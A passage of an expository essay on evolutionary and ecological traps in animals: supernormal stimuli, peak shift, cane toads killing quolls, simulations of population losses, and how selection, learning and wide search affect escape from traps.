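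Red is the parent's real color, so the evidence for a supernormal stimulus comes from other tests, which Tinbergen and Perdeck published in 1950. Their chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks little like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, retested the rod on a related species, mostly using chicks from an incubator that had never seen an adult gull. In one test, 31 chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 times at a cardboard head. In another, 22 chicks pecked 20.9 times at the rod and 10.4 times at the head. A third test, also with 22 chicks, found no significant difference (22.0 and 20.1). Most of the other models in that test shared several of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suspects that they made the chicks peck more at everything.

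Only some exaggerated features increased pecking. Adding white stripes to the cardboard beak raised the rate from 10.4 to 17.1 pecks, but doubling the beak's length or making it as thin as the rod made no significant difference. A head with a long, thin, red beak and no stripes got fewer pecks than an ordinary head. The chicks' preference for width had an upper limit. When Ross-Smith tested rods from 1 to 12 millimeters thick on 54 chicks, pecking peaked at about 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 millimeters and fell to 15.7 for the 12-millimeter rod.

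Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's beak from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow. But when Ross-Smith showed chicks a model of that view, they pecked at it no more than at a model of the side view. A better explanation may be that the rod looks like food. Chicks tended to choose food that was thin, red or striped, as worms can be. Ross-Smith also cites earlier work in which chicks called to model heads but were fairly quiet while pecking vigorously at rods. The preference could still be an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

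### Oversized and high-contrast eggs

Birds show similar preferences when they incubate eggs. In a demonstration from Tinbergen's 1951 book, which Enquist and colleagues reproduce, an oystercatcher could choose among three eggs. The smallest was the normal size for its species, and the bird favored the largest.

Color matters too. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist describe an experiment in which herring gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two gray dummy eggs on the rim of the nest, but did not reliably prefer a pure white egg to a darker one. Ringed plovers, whose own eggs have dark brown speckles on light brown, preferred dummies with black speckles on white. Nobody tested the plovers on other levels of contrast, so it is unclear where their preference would have peaked.

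### Beetles on beer bottles

In September 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects near Dongara in Western Australia when they found a male jewel beetle gripping a discarded beer bottle, a squat brown type that Australians call a "stubbie". KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), which quotes their 1983 paper, reports that the beetle was trying to mate with the bottle and held on when they shook it. They found three more stubbies nearby, two with males on top.

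The researchers then placed four stubby beer bottles on open ground where passing males could see them. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed him.

A female jewel beetle is golden brown and dimpled, and much larger than a male. The beer bottles were also golden brown, were larger still, and had rows of small bumps near the base. Beer did not attract the males, since the bottles were dry and the males did not gather at the open end. Males normally fly a meter or two above the ground to look for the flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. Females may also attract males by scent. *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879* (Bellamy and Weir, 2008) reports an entomologist's observation that males flew to females perched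 in foliage and releasing pheromones. If females do attract males by scent, the look of a bottle was enough to attract males without it.

Gwynne and Rentz inferred which features mattered from the bottles' resemblance to females. They did not vary color, size and bumps separately, and males in the field test had no female to choose instead. The test therefore shows that bottles attract males strongly, but not that males prefer them to real females.

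Trying to mate with a bottle could seriously harm a male. One stayed on his bottle while ants bit his exposed genitals. KUNC describes males wasting hours on bottles and often dying in the sun. A male that stays until someone removes him can't be fertilizing eggs, so this is clearly divergence if females are within reach. But Scientific American notes that nobody has studied the effect on the beetle population. KUNC's report that brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles seems to be based on a rumor.

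### Asymmetric selection

Responses may keep increasing beyond a stimulus's natural range because errors in one direction used to reduce fitness more than errors in the other. Staddon (1975) proposed this explanation, known as asymmetric selection, in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*. A nesting bird may often encounter objects smaller than a healthy egg, such as pebbles or stunted eggs, but it hardly ever encounters an egg-shaped object that is much too big. Selection therefore acts against birds that settle for small objects, but not against birds that prefer oversized ones. A preference for eggs somewhat larger than its own may even be the safest, because a bird that misjudges size is then less likely to choose a pebble.

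The same reasoning could apply to the beetles. A male that prefers larger partners is less likely to waste time on other males, and before people threw bottles out of cars, there was probably nothing large, brown and shiny enough to make this preference harmful.

### Peak shift

Psychologists have found a similar bias in animals that learn to tell two stimuli apart. In 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers but not at light of a nearby wavelength. When he tested them on other wavelengths, they pecked most at one they had never been trained on, on the opposite side of 550 from the unrewarded light. This effect is called *peak shift*, and it was larger when the two training lights were closer together in wavelength.

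Ghirlanda and Enquist explain the shift by the degree of overlap between stimuli in their effects on the sense organs. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, has a row of receptors that each respond best to one color. Color 5 activates receptor 5 with strength 3, receptors 4 and 6 with strength 2, and receptors 3 and 7 with strength 1. The other colors follow the same pattern, each centered on its own receptor.

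To find the overlap between two colors, multiply their effects on each receptor and add up the results. Colors 5 and 6 both activate receptors 4 to 7, so their overlap is

(2 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 2) = 16

Color 5 overlaps with itself by 19. If an animal has learned that color 5 brings food and color 4 does not, the model scores each color by its overlap with color 5 minus its overlap with color 4. A higher score predicts a stronger response.

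| Color | Overlap with 5 (food) | Overlap with 4 (no food) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 19 | −3 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The animal has seen only colors 4 and 5, but it should respond most to 6 and 7. Those colors look somewhat unlike color 5, which brought food, but they look even less like color 4, which brought nothing. Past color 7, the response weakens because the colors have little in common with either 4 or 5. If the unrewarded color had been 1 instead of 4, it would have barely overlapped with color 5, and the response would have peaked at 5.

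Intensity works differently, because a brighter light or louder sound activates the same receptors more strongly. Suppose an unrewarded light activates a receptor with strength 2 and a rewarded one with strength 4. A light that activates it with strength s then scores 4s − 2s = 2s. The rewarded light scores 8, one twice as strong scores 16, and the score keeps rising until the receptor reaches its limit. In an experiment with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rats rewarded for the louder noise responded more as the noise got louder, while rats rewarded for the quieter one responded more as it got quieter.

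Peak shift in an individual requires learning, so it can't explain why an incubator-hatched gull pecks at a rod. But the model does not depend on how the animal acquired its responses, and natural selection could shape them as training does. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on many kinds of animals and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. On this view, a plover prefers high contrast because its ancestors had to tell speckled eggs from sand and gravel. Peak shift describes how a nervous system extends its responses to new stimuli, so it is compatible with asymmetric selection, which concerns the mistakes that reduced fitness in the past.

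### How often exaggeration works

Most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response. In Ghirlanda and Enquist's review, when a change rearranged stimulation without making it more intense, as a change of color does, responses peaked close to familiar stimuli and were not much stronger there than to the familiar stimuli themselves. Responses that kept rising were common only when the change increased intensity. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) likewise describes peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference.

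Even for intensity, a preference may seem unlimited because the test didn't include extreme enough stimuli. Experimenters trained twelve pigeons to tell two light intensities apart, and all twelve birds responded most to an intensity beyond the rewarded one. The experimenters tested six birds with only three intensities beyond it, and two of those birds responded most to the most extreme. They tested the other six over a wider range, and every bird's response peaked and then fell.

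Peak shift also requires a similar stimulus that the animal has learned to avoid. Pigeons that had learned to respond to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence responded most to the tone itself. The simple overlap model doesn't always predict the size of the shift. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports that poultry chicks showed a smaller shift after learning to tell apart similar colors than after learning to tell apart very different ones, whereas the model and the results from Hanson's pigeons suggest that similar colors should produce the larger shift.

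Still, supernormal responses also occur outside the laboratory. Ross-Smith's review reports that female widowbirds prefer males with artificially lengthened tails, and that female least auklets prefer males with crests, although males of their own species have none. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, chicks pecked more at a red beak with the black tip that adults have in winter than at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season. These examples show that the natural stimulus is sometimes not the most effective one, but positive cases alone can't show how common this is.

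### Where the extreme stimulus comes from

How much a supernormal stimulus harms an animal depends partly on what its surroundings contain. Male jewel beetles could have had the same preference for large, shiny brown objects long before there were bottles, with little or no harm. Bottles made the preference harmful without any change in the beetles, just as adding shrubs created a severe trap for birds that still followed their old rule.

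Enquist and colleagues simulated a case in which other animals supply the stimulus. A signaler benefits from all the effort x that a responder makes, while the responder gains x − x². The responder gains the most, 0.25, from an effort of 0.5. If a signaler gets it to make an effort of 0.8, the responder gains only 0.16. The responder has an inherited response to each possible appearance of the signaler and does no searching.

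In a simulation, populations of 100 signalers and 100 responders evolved for 15,000 generations. When signalers had only one possible appearance, responders kept to the optimal level of effort. When signalers had two or more, new appearances kept arising that drew too much effort from responders, and the average effort rose with the number of appearances available. Replacing the fixed list of responses with a small neural network, which generalizes from one appearance to another, reduced the excess effort but didn't eliminate it. Giving the network's artificial eye more receptors made the network easier to exploit on average, probably because it could perceive more kinds of stimuli.

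Signalers such as cuckoos evolve to exploit the animals that respond to them. The beetles' bottles came from people, who also make exaggerated stimuli for themselves. An animal that doesn't make exaggerated stimuli or search widely for them can still lose all its fitness to one, but only if something else puts it within reach. If a response peaks and then falls as the stimulus becomes more extreme, as the gull chicks' response did with thicker rods, an object past the peak would do less harm than one at the peak.

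## How large the losses get and whether selection repairs them

Mayflies and reed warblers show no sign of planning, yet they can lose a whole clutch or brood to one mistake. Such a loss may still hardly affect the species, so the severity of divergence has three separate measures: how much fitness an animal loses by making the mistake, what share of the population makes it, and whether the population survives.

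The average loss is the loss per mistake times the share of animals that make it. Cuckoos use about 6% of British reed warbler nests, for example, so the warblers lose about 6% of their broods on average. The faster a population would otherwise grow, the larger the loss it can bear. One that would grow by 7% a year still grows slightly after losing 6% of its fitness (1.07 × 0.94 is just over 1) but shrinks after losing 7%. One that would grow by 50% a year can lose up to a third without shrinking.

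Researchers often know one of these measures and not the others. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* reports that the native North American butterfly *Anthocharis midea* lays eggs on introduced garlic mustard, sometimes by preference, and that its caterpillars can't survive there. Every egg laid on the plant is lost, but the effect on the butterfly's numbers is still unknown. Effects on numbers can also take years to appear. Van Grunsven (2020) tested artificial light on wild moth populations and found no effect for two years, then lower numbers in the next three.

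### Northern quolls and cane toads

The northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial, eats insects, lizards, frogs and fruit. In 1935 people released cane toads in Queensland, and the toads have spread across northern Australia since. Their poison is very different from anything in native frogs, so a predator that eats a toad as it would a frog often dies.

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) released 62 captive-raised young quolls at five sites with toads. Half of the quolls had first received taste-aversion training, in which they ate a small dead toad laced with a chemical that causes nausea. At least five of the 17 untrained males died from attacking toads, some within hours of release. Two trained males died the same way, but the researchers confirmed no such deaths among females.

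Male quolls are bolder than females and tend to bite a large toad without sniffing it first, whereas a more cautious female may survive the encounter and learn from it. Quolls are surely more flexible than mayflies, but biting a toad without sniffing it can't involve much planning.

The estimated daily survival rate was 0.58 for untrained male quolls and 0.88 for trained males. It was 0.84 for untrained females and 0.94 for trained females. These estimates count quolls that left the area as dead, so real survival was higher. Male deaths also matter less to a population than female deaths, because a few surviving males can father many litters.

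Wild quoll populations have still collapsed. In Kakadu National Park, numbers crashed soon after toads arrived, and several populations died out. In *Impacts of invasive cane toads on an Endangered marsupial predator*, Doody, McHenry and colleagues (2021) used automatic cameras to monitor quolls in two gorges in the Kimberley region of Western Australia for five years. At Emma Gorge, detections fell from 1.39 per 100 camera-nights to none. At El Questro Gorge they fell by 70%, from 2.71 to an average of 0.81, which includes a season when toads had only just arrived. One camera there photographed at least 16 different quolls between June 2012 and January 15, 2013. It recorded its first toad on January 20 and no more quolls before it stopped in April.

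Toads are the most likely cause, given the timing, though Doody and colleagues had no toad-free gorge for comparison and couldn't rule out disease. Rock rats also declined, by 56% in one gorge and 38% in the other, although the researchers expected the quolls' small prey to increase once the quolls were gone. Something besides the loss of quolls was therefore affecting small mammals. The number of scaly-tailed possums, which eat mostly plants, stayed stable.

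Other predators have suffered similar losses. Eating toads has cut some freshwater crocodile populations by more than 70%, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024). *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports declines of more than 90% in yellow-spotted monitors, which are large lizards.

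Success with captive quolls raised hopes of protecting wild ones. Webb, Legge and colleagues, in *Can we mitigate cane toad impacts on northern quolls*, suggested that one round of baiting might be enough, because each generation of quolls at Kakadu learned to avoid toads. Indigo (2023), in *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, reports a field test in which three quoll populations received training baits before the toads came and four did not. Quoll numbers fell more at the baited sites (94%) than at the unbaited ones (65%).

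The baits seem unlikely to have made things that much worse. The researchers hadn't assigned the sites at random, so the baited populations may have been in more danger from the start. The dose may also have been too low, and most trained animals lost their aversion within 120 days. Baiting looks more promising for crocodiles. Ward-Fear and colleagues laid 2,395 baits in four gorge systems, and wild crocodiles quickly learned to avoid the toad baits while still taking chicken. Another trial with quolls was under way in late 2025, according to the National Indigenous Times article *Dambimangari rangers recognised for Indigenous-led science teaching quolls to avoid cane toads*.

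### Which traps threaten whole populations

We have little direct evidence of how most traps affect the survival of populations. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) point out that nobody has empirically assessed how much evolutionary traps matter for conservation, and that the belief that they cause rapid declines is based almost entirely on simulations. Simulations can still show which traps ought to be dangerous.

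Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, simulated migratory birds that choose territories one after another. Let A be the trap's share of the free territories, and let g be the chance that a bird would choose the trap if both habitats were equally available. The chance that the bird settles in the trap is then

A g / [A g + (1 − A)(1 − g)]

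In the table, the population in good habitat grows by 7% a year, about the rate in the model's best habitat. The other inputs are invented, and the calculation does not account for territories filling up as birds arrive.

| Trap's share of territories | Preference for the trap (g) | Yearly change in the trap | Birds that settle in the trap | Yearly change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −10% | 31% | +2% |
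| 50% | 0.5 | −10% | 50% | −1.5% |
| 50% | 0.8 | −10% | 80% | −7% |
| 10% | 0.8 | −100% | 31% | −26% |

The population can survive an attractive trap that is rare and only moderately bad. It shrinks if the same trap covers half the land, and it collapses if the trap covers just a tenth of the land but kills every bird that settles there.

Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, found a similar result for metapopulations, groups of local populations linked by animals that move between them. They compared 2,688 simulated metapopulations with and without traps. Traps did the most damage when they were common, highly attractive and very harmful, a combination the researchers call "triple jeopardy". In the median case, traps lowered the growth rate by about 45%. The researchers deliberately covered a wide range of conditions, up to landscapes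 made entirely of traps, so this figure isn't an estimate for real landscapes.

Hale and colleagues also found that traps that reduced survival slowed population growth more than traps that reduced breeding. Animals that travel widely were more vulnerable, perhaps because they come across more traps. In an earlier model, migratory songbirds were likely to die out locally once traps exceeded 30% of the habitat, but Hale and colleagues found no such threshold when habitats varied continuously in quality. In rare cases a trap even helped, because one that did little harm and lay in the middle of the landscape could serve as a stepping stone between good patches.

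Fletcher and colleagues compared two ways a trap can arise. In one, the best habitat deteriorates but birds still prefer it, as young penguins do with waters that have lost their fish. In the other, people add a harmful habitat that looks good, as a road does to a mayfly. Simulated populations died out more often when the best habitat deteriorated, mainly because an added trap leaves the good habitat in place. When the researchers made average habitat quality the same in both cases, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

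Traps can also be more dangerous to a population that is already small. Suppose there are 100 territories in a preferred trap, where a bird leaves 0.8 descendants on average, and 200 in good habitat, where it leaves 1.1. When 300 birds fill the landscape, 200 of them use the good habitat because the trap is full, and the population replaces itself exactly: (100 × 0.8 + 200 × 1.1) / 300 = 1. If a hard winter leaves only 150 birds, the trap still fills first, so only 50 birds use the good habitat and the average falls to 0.9. With 100 birds or fewer, all of them can settle in the trap, and the average is 0.8.

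In Fletcher and colleagues' model, many populations lasted the full 100 years after the trap appeared, some because enough good habitat remained and others because their preferences evolved. By contrast, *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats*, a 2004 review, had concluded from the theory of the time that a trap would drive a local population to extinction under most circumstances.

### How typical the severe cases are

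The known cases are likely to be worse than the average mistake. Researchers are drawn to a road covered in dead insects or a gorge that has lost its quolls, and can publish what they find, but a mistake that reduces an animal's offspring by 2% could go undetected for decades. Ecologists have also proposed far more traps than they have proved.

Some severe cases must also go unrecorded, because a population can die out before anyone studies it. Doody and colleagues note that once an invasive species has spread, it is usually too late to get a baseline count of the animals it harms.

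In familiar conditions, animals can choose very well. Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, summarize tests on eight populations of Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America. None of these populations was changing its diet at the time. In each one, the more females preferred to lay their eggs on a plant, the better their young survived on it.

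Small losses in familiar surroundings are expected in any population that has lasted for thousands of generations. It must have replaced itself on average, so the losses from its usual behavior can't have been large enough to prevent that. Selection has also had time to remove the worst mistakes. Both points apply equally to animals that plan, so such small losses are poor evidence that a lack of planning keeps losses small.

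Changed surroundings are a fairer test of how large the losses get. The quolls and monitors show that losses there can be severe at every level from the individual to the population. Nobody knows what share of animals in changed surroundings lose that much.

### What selection needs

Selection can repair a harmful response only if animals differ in that response and their young inherit the difference. Fletcher and colleagues track this with the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. Let g now be an animal's preference for the good habitat and w the number of descendants it leaves, with bars for averages. The change in average preference over one generation is

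Δḡ = Cov(w, g) / w̄ + E(wΔg) / w̄

The covariance is positive when animals with a stronger preference for the good habitat leave more descendants. The other term covers differences between parents and their young, and is zero if the young copy their parents exactly.

Suppose an animal leaves an average of 1.1 descendants in good habitat and 0.8 in a trap. Half the population chooses the good habitat 20% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The two halves average 0.86 and 0.92 descendants per animal, for an overall average of 0.89, so the population shrinks by 11%. The covariance between preference for good habitat and number of descendants is 0.003, and the average preference rises from 0.300 to about 0.303. If half the animals never chose the good habitat and half chose it 60% of the time, average preference and average number of descendants would start out the same, but preference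 would rise to about 0.33, about nine times as fast. If every animal chose it 30% of the time, preference wouldn't change.

In the full model, how much offspring differed at random from their parents was also one of the strongest influences on whether a population died out, persisted or escaped the trap. The population's initial size had the least influence of the factors tested.

A very harmful trap makes a population evolve quickly, but it also destroys that population. In another invented example, 10 of 1,000 animals inherit a tendency to avoid poisonous prey. Those 10 leave an average of one descendant each, and the other 990 leave an average of 0.2.

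| Generation | Avoiders | Others | Avoiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 198 | 5% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 86% |

After four generations, selection has almost repaired the behavior, but only a dozen animals are left, and one bad season could kill them all. A population that started with 50 animals would probably have had no avoiders. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* describes this danger, in which a population falls below a critical size before it can adapt.

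Some quolls may have an inborn aversion to toads, which would give selection variation to act on. Indigo suggests that earlier studies of taste-aversion training may have mistaken this aversion for a lasting effect of the training. Among monitors, recovery seems to depend on the species. Lace monitors decline when toads first arrive but are common at many sites that toads colonized long ago, whereas yellow-spotted monitors remain rare wherever there are toads.

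A mild trap gives a population more time to adapt, but selection for avoiding it is weaker. If animals that avoid the trap leave 4% more descendants than the rest, they need about 117 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. For slow-maturing sea turtles, that would take thousands of years.

The kind of harm also limits which repairs are possible. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, a modeling study of insects whose young develop inside other insects, describes how parasitoids can evolve either to avoid a newly arrived host that kills their young or to survive in it. A predator of toads might likewise evolve either caution around them or resistance to their poison. Mayflies that lay their eggs on dry asphalt would have to evolve avoidance, since it is hard to imagine an egg that could hatch there. Selection won't favor a defense that does more harm than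 good, as egg rejection can when cuckoos are rare.

### Moths from lit towns

The best-known sign that selection may be reducing moths' attraction to artificial lights comes from the spindle ermine, a small European moth. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected young caterpillars from five brightly lit places and six dark ones in Switzerland and France and raised them in the same conditions. They released the adults at one end of a large cage with a light trap at the other and counted how many the trap had caught after eight hours. Moths from lit places flew to the light 30% less than moths from dark places.

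In *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024) measured 680 of the same moths, which had been frozen since the experiment. The wings of urban males were 3.9% smaller in area than those of rural males, and the wings of urban females were 2% narrower. Females with smaller wings were also less likely to have flown to the light, and males showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Urban moths may therefore avoid lamps partly because they fly less. If so, selection has changed how often moths get close to a lamp, but not the reflex that traps them there.

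Selection for avoiding lamps may not have caused any of this. The caterpillars had spent their first days in the wild, where their mothers had lived, so the difference could come from early experience or the mothers' condition instead of genes. Suitable plants are also scattered in towns, which can favor insects that stay put even without lamps. A moth that seldom flies far is safer but may be worse off in other ways, since isolated populations exchange fewer genes.

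In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025) found few other experiments of this kind. In one, urban spiders avoided light less than rural ones did, which might help them catch prey near lamps. In another, urban and rural tiger mosquitoes showed no evolved difference in how light affected their dormancy. Both experiments, like the ermine study, could not rule out effects carried over from the wild.

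Raising several generations in the laboratory removes most of that doubt, but Tüzün and colleagues knew of only three such experiments that also manipulated light. A ground cricket and the latticed heath moth showed no sign of adaptation. In a fruit fly, light at night affected urban populations less than rural ones, which the experimenters interpreted as adaptation. The cricket and heath moth experiments mainly measured dormancy, growth and survival, so they are weak evidence about whether insects can evolve to stop flying to lamps. So far, evidence from only one species suggests that they can, and that evidence is incomplete.

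### Butterflies that evolved quickly

Edith's checkerspot shows that a preference can evolve quickly while much else may lag behind. At Rabbit Meadow in California, females once laid their eggs mainly on *Pedicularis*, a long-lived plant. They avoided *Collinsia*, a small annual that withered before their caterpillars had grown enough. From about 1967, logging killed the *Pedicularis* in some patches, and fires that the loggers set made *Collinsia* live longer. Caterpillars then survived better on *Collinsia* in the clearings than on *Pedicularis* in the nearby forest. By the mid-1980s the butterflies had colonized all the larger clearings, and their preference shifted measurably away from *Pedicularis* in just five generations, between 1984 and 1989.

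Their other habits didn't adapt as quickly. A female would drop to the ground and search for the base of the plant, as she would on *Pedicularis*, although this *Collinsia* has no base to lay under. She laid about 50 eggs at a time, while butterflies long adapted to *Collinsia* lay five to seven, and she favored plants that were already dying. Some butterflies also flew from the clearings into the forest, where they spread a preference for *Collinsia* that was harmful there.

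After three years of bad weather, preference began to shift back, and by 2001 nobody could find eggs on *Collinsia*. In 2002 and 2003 Singer and Parmesan got local butterflies to lay on both plants. Some caterpillars survived in 38 of 75 groups on *Pedicularis* but in 27 of 84 on *Collinsia*, mostly because those plants died. Butterflies brought in from a population adapted to *Collinsia* did best. These results show evolutionary lag unusually clearly, because the better behavior already existed in the same species and worked at the same site. However, the local butterflies in the test came from the forest, because those in the clearings had died out.

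At Schneider's Meadow in Nevada, the butterflies adapted more completely and died out as a result. Singer and Parmesan (2018) describe in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response* how cattle ranching introduced a European plantain. On the native *Collinsia*, a female that fed longer as a caterpillar could lay more eggs, but she laid them later, and more of her young starved when the plants dried up. The plantain removed this tradeoff, and caterpillars survived better on it from the start. Over the following decades, the population evolved to lay its eggs only on the plantain.

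After the cattle left in 2005, tall grass grew around the plantain and shaded the caterpillars, which need warmth. The butterflies died out within about three years. *Collinsia* still grew in drier spots that the change hadn't affected, so the population could have survived if some females had kept laying eggs on it. Singer and Parmesan had predicted the danger in 1993. In 2013 and 2014, butterflies that fed only on *Collinsia* recolonized the meadow.

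Until 2005, females at Schneider's Meadow that laid their eggs on plantain made the better choice. Each step toward complete dependence on plantain raised fitness at the time, and selection can't preserve an old habit for possible later use. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer counts six changes of host plant in this species over 50 years of study and says that even these butterflies can't evolve as fast as people alter their habitats.

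Taylor's checkerspot, a critically endangered butterfly of Oregon and Washington, came to depend on the same plantain over a century ago. Severns and Guzman-Martinez (2021) report in *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions* that a plant disease from Europe now kills the plantain's leaves for about 60 days each winter, while the caterpillars are feeding. *Collinsia* is the only native plant that could feed them during that time, and it is rare where they live. According to UT Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*, conservation biologists have long suspected that a similar dependence on human land use caused many butterfly extinctions in Europe, but the butterflies there evolved it before records were kept.

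## Whether learning and planning widen or narrow the gap

Edith's checkerspot evolved new preferences within a few generations, but people changed its meadows faster. An animal that learns can change its behavior within a season, or even an afternoon, without waiting for selection. An animal that plans might avoid a mistake it has never made. Both abilities should narrow the gap, but they also help an animal find more of whatever it responds to, including things that harm it.

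### Searching for the best cue

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how search can do harm. An animal compares n options and takes the one with the strongest cue. An ordinary option's fitness equals the strength of its cue, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. But 5% of options are traps, with a stronger cue than any ordinary option and a fitness of zero.

The animal escapes only if none of its n options is a trap, and the chance of that is 0.95^n. It then gets the best of n ordinary options, which averages n / (n + 1). Its expected fitness is therefore

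0.95^n × n / (n + 1)

An animal that takes the first option it meets has an expected fitness of 0.475. Comparing 4 options raises this to 0.65, but comparing 10 gives only 0.54. With 50 options it falls to 0.075, because there is a 92% chance that at least one of them is a trap. An animal that compares 14 or more options does worse than one that doesn't compare at all.

If t is the share of options that are traps, adding one more option to n raises expected fitness only when t is less than 1/(n + 1)². When 5% of options are traps, a fourth option helps because the threshold is 1/16, or 6.25%, but a fifth does harm because the threshold falls to 1/25, or 4%. If 1% of options were traps, the animal could compare 10 before further search lowered its expected fitness.

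In this model, an animal that compares 50 options and one that compares none both get zero from a trap. Severe losses therefore don't require search, but search can make them much more common by leading the animal into traps more often.

The harm from searching depends on the traps having the strongest cues. If their cues were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, like those of ordinary options, the most attractive option would be a trap 5% of the time, however many the animal compared. Expected fitness would be 0.95 × n / (n + 1), which keeps rising with n and reaches 0.93 at 50 options. Comparing many options is therefore dangerous when traps are more attractive than anything else, as Robertson and Hutto's severe traps are.

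### Adding feedback and prediction

The animal in this model never finds out that it has made a mistake. Suppose it makes five choices in its life, each from a fresh set of options, and the fitness from them adds up. The table compares an animal that never learns, one that recognizes and avoids all traps after falling into its first, and one that is killed by its first trap.

| Options compared each time | Never learns | Learns from its first trap | Dies in its first trap |
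|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.08 |

Wide search becomes the best strategy again if the animal survives its first trap and learns from it, but it is disastrous if the first trap is fatal. An animal that compares 50 options will probably lose its first choice to a trap, but if it survives and learns, it then has four good choices. Learning does nothing for an animal that sees only one option at a time, because it has no better option to take when it recognizes a trap.

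Prediction can help even when the first mistake is fatal. Suppose an animal that chooses once can recognize nine out of ten traps in advance and ignore them. With 50 options, its expected fitness is 0.76, higher than any animal without this ability can achieve. But if it uses its intelligence to compare 500 options, its expected fitness falls to 0.08, about the same as that of an animal that compares 50 and recognizes no traps. Planning therefore narrows the gap only if the ability to recognize traps improves enough to make up for the wider search.

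### When animals can learn their way out

Real animals often don't get the feedback the learner in the table receives. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (Greggor et al., 2019) distinguishes traps that an animal faces only once from those it can face repeatedly. An animal can't learn from its own experience if its first mistake kills it or if it makes the choice only once in its life. Mayflies choosing where to lay their eggs and turtle hatchlings crawling from the nest get only one attempt.

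An animal may repeat a mistake without learning from it. To learn, it has to perceive the cue, respond, experience the result and connect that result with what it did. Fathead minnows in cloudy water don't see an unfamiliar predator well enough to learn to respond to it. A frog often leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so if the pond dries up and her tadpoles die, she never finds out. An animal that catches a disease from another may fall ill too late to link the illness to the contact. An approaching train may hit an animal so soon after the first cue that the animal has no time to respond.

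An animal that notices a bad result may still have good reason to ignore it. If a food source has always been unreliable, several failures in a row look like bad luck. Suppose one plant has given a good meal on half of an animal's visits and another on 95%. Three failures in a row would happen by chance one time in 8 at the unreliable plant, but only one time in 8,000 at the reliable one. The animal should take much longer to give up on the unreliable plant, even if both have become worthless. Psychologists call this persistence the partial reinforcement effect.

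The opposite mistake, avoiding something good, can be even harder to correct, because an animal that never tries a new food or enters a restored habitat gets no evidence that it was wrong to stay away. According to Greggor and colleagues, animals should be more willing to experiment if unfamiliar options in their evolutionary past were sometimes very good and seldom dangerous to try. A species that evolved among many poisonous prey would be unlikely to try a harmless new one. Experimenting also benefits an animal more if it has a long life ahead in which to use what it learns.

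The animal then has to apply the lesson to the right things. Northern quolls that survive eating a small, mildly poisonous toad can learn to avoid large toads that would kill them. Chicks that have eaten many palatable new foods become less wary of the next one, which is useful unless that food is poisonous. Ocean plastic gives off dimethyl sulfide, a smell that may guide young penguins to plankton. Many seabirds that forage by this smell are prone to mistake plastic for food.

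For these reasons, Greggor and colleagues consider general learning ability a poor predictor of which animals escape traps. Some primates have learned to disarm snares, which a snail could not do, but humans still eat too much sugar and fat. Escape depends more on whether a particular trap gives the animal information it can perceive and use.

Temperament also matters, because bold animals approach more new things and so have more chances to learn and to get hurt. Some researchers have suggested that bold animals learn new activities faster but are slower to learn what to avoid. Greggor and colleagues think this is probably too simple, since the link between personality and learning seems to vary with the task.

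### Learning that leads into a trap

Some animals are in a trap only because they learned. Cape gannets, large seabirds, feed on the waste that fishing boats throw overboard. At first this is sensible, because the birds get a meal with little flying. But they learn to associate boats with food and start to follow them. This changes where they travel and leads them to eat too much low-quality food that is unsuitable for their chicks.

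A gannet that couldn't learn this association would have to keep looking for live fish. For the birds that do learn it, feedback makes the problem worse, since each trip to a boat brings an easy meal. Greggor and colleagues think the gannets are unlikely to stop, because they would have to learn to avoid something that seems rewarding. The harm to the chick comes later and elsewhere. Learning makes an animal better at getting what its reward system rewards, and in this case those rewards don't reflect most of what the chick needs.

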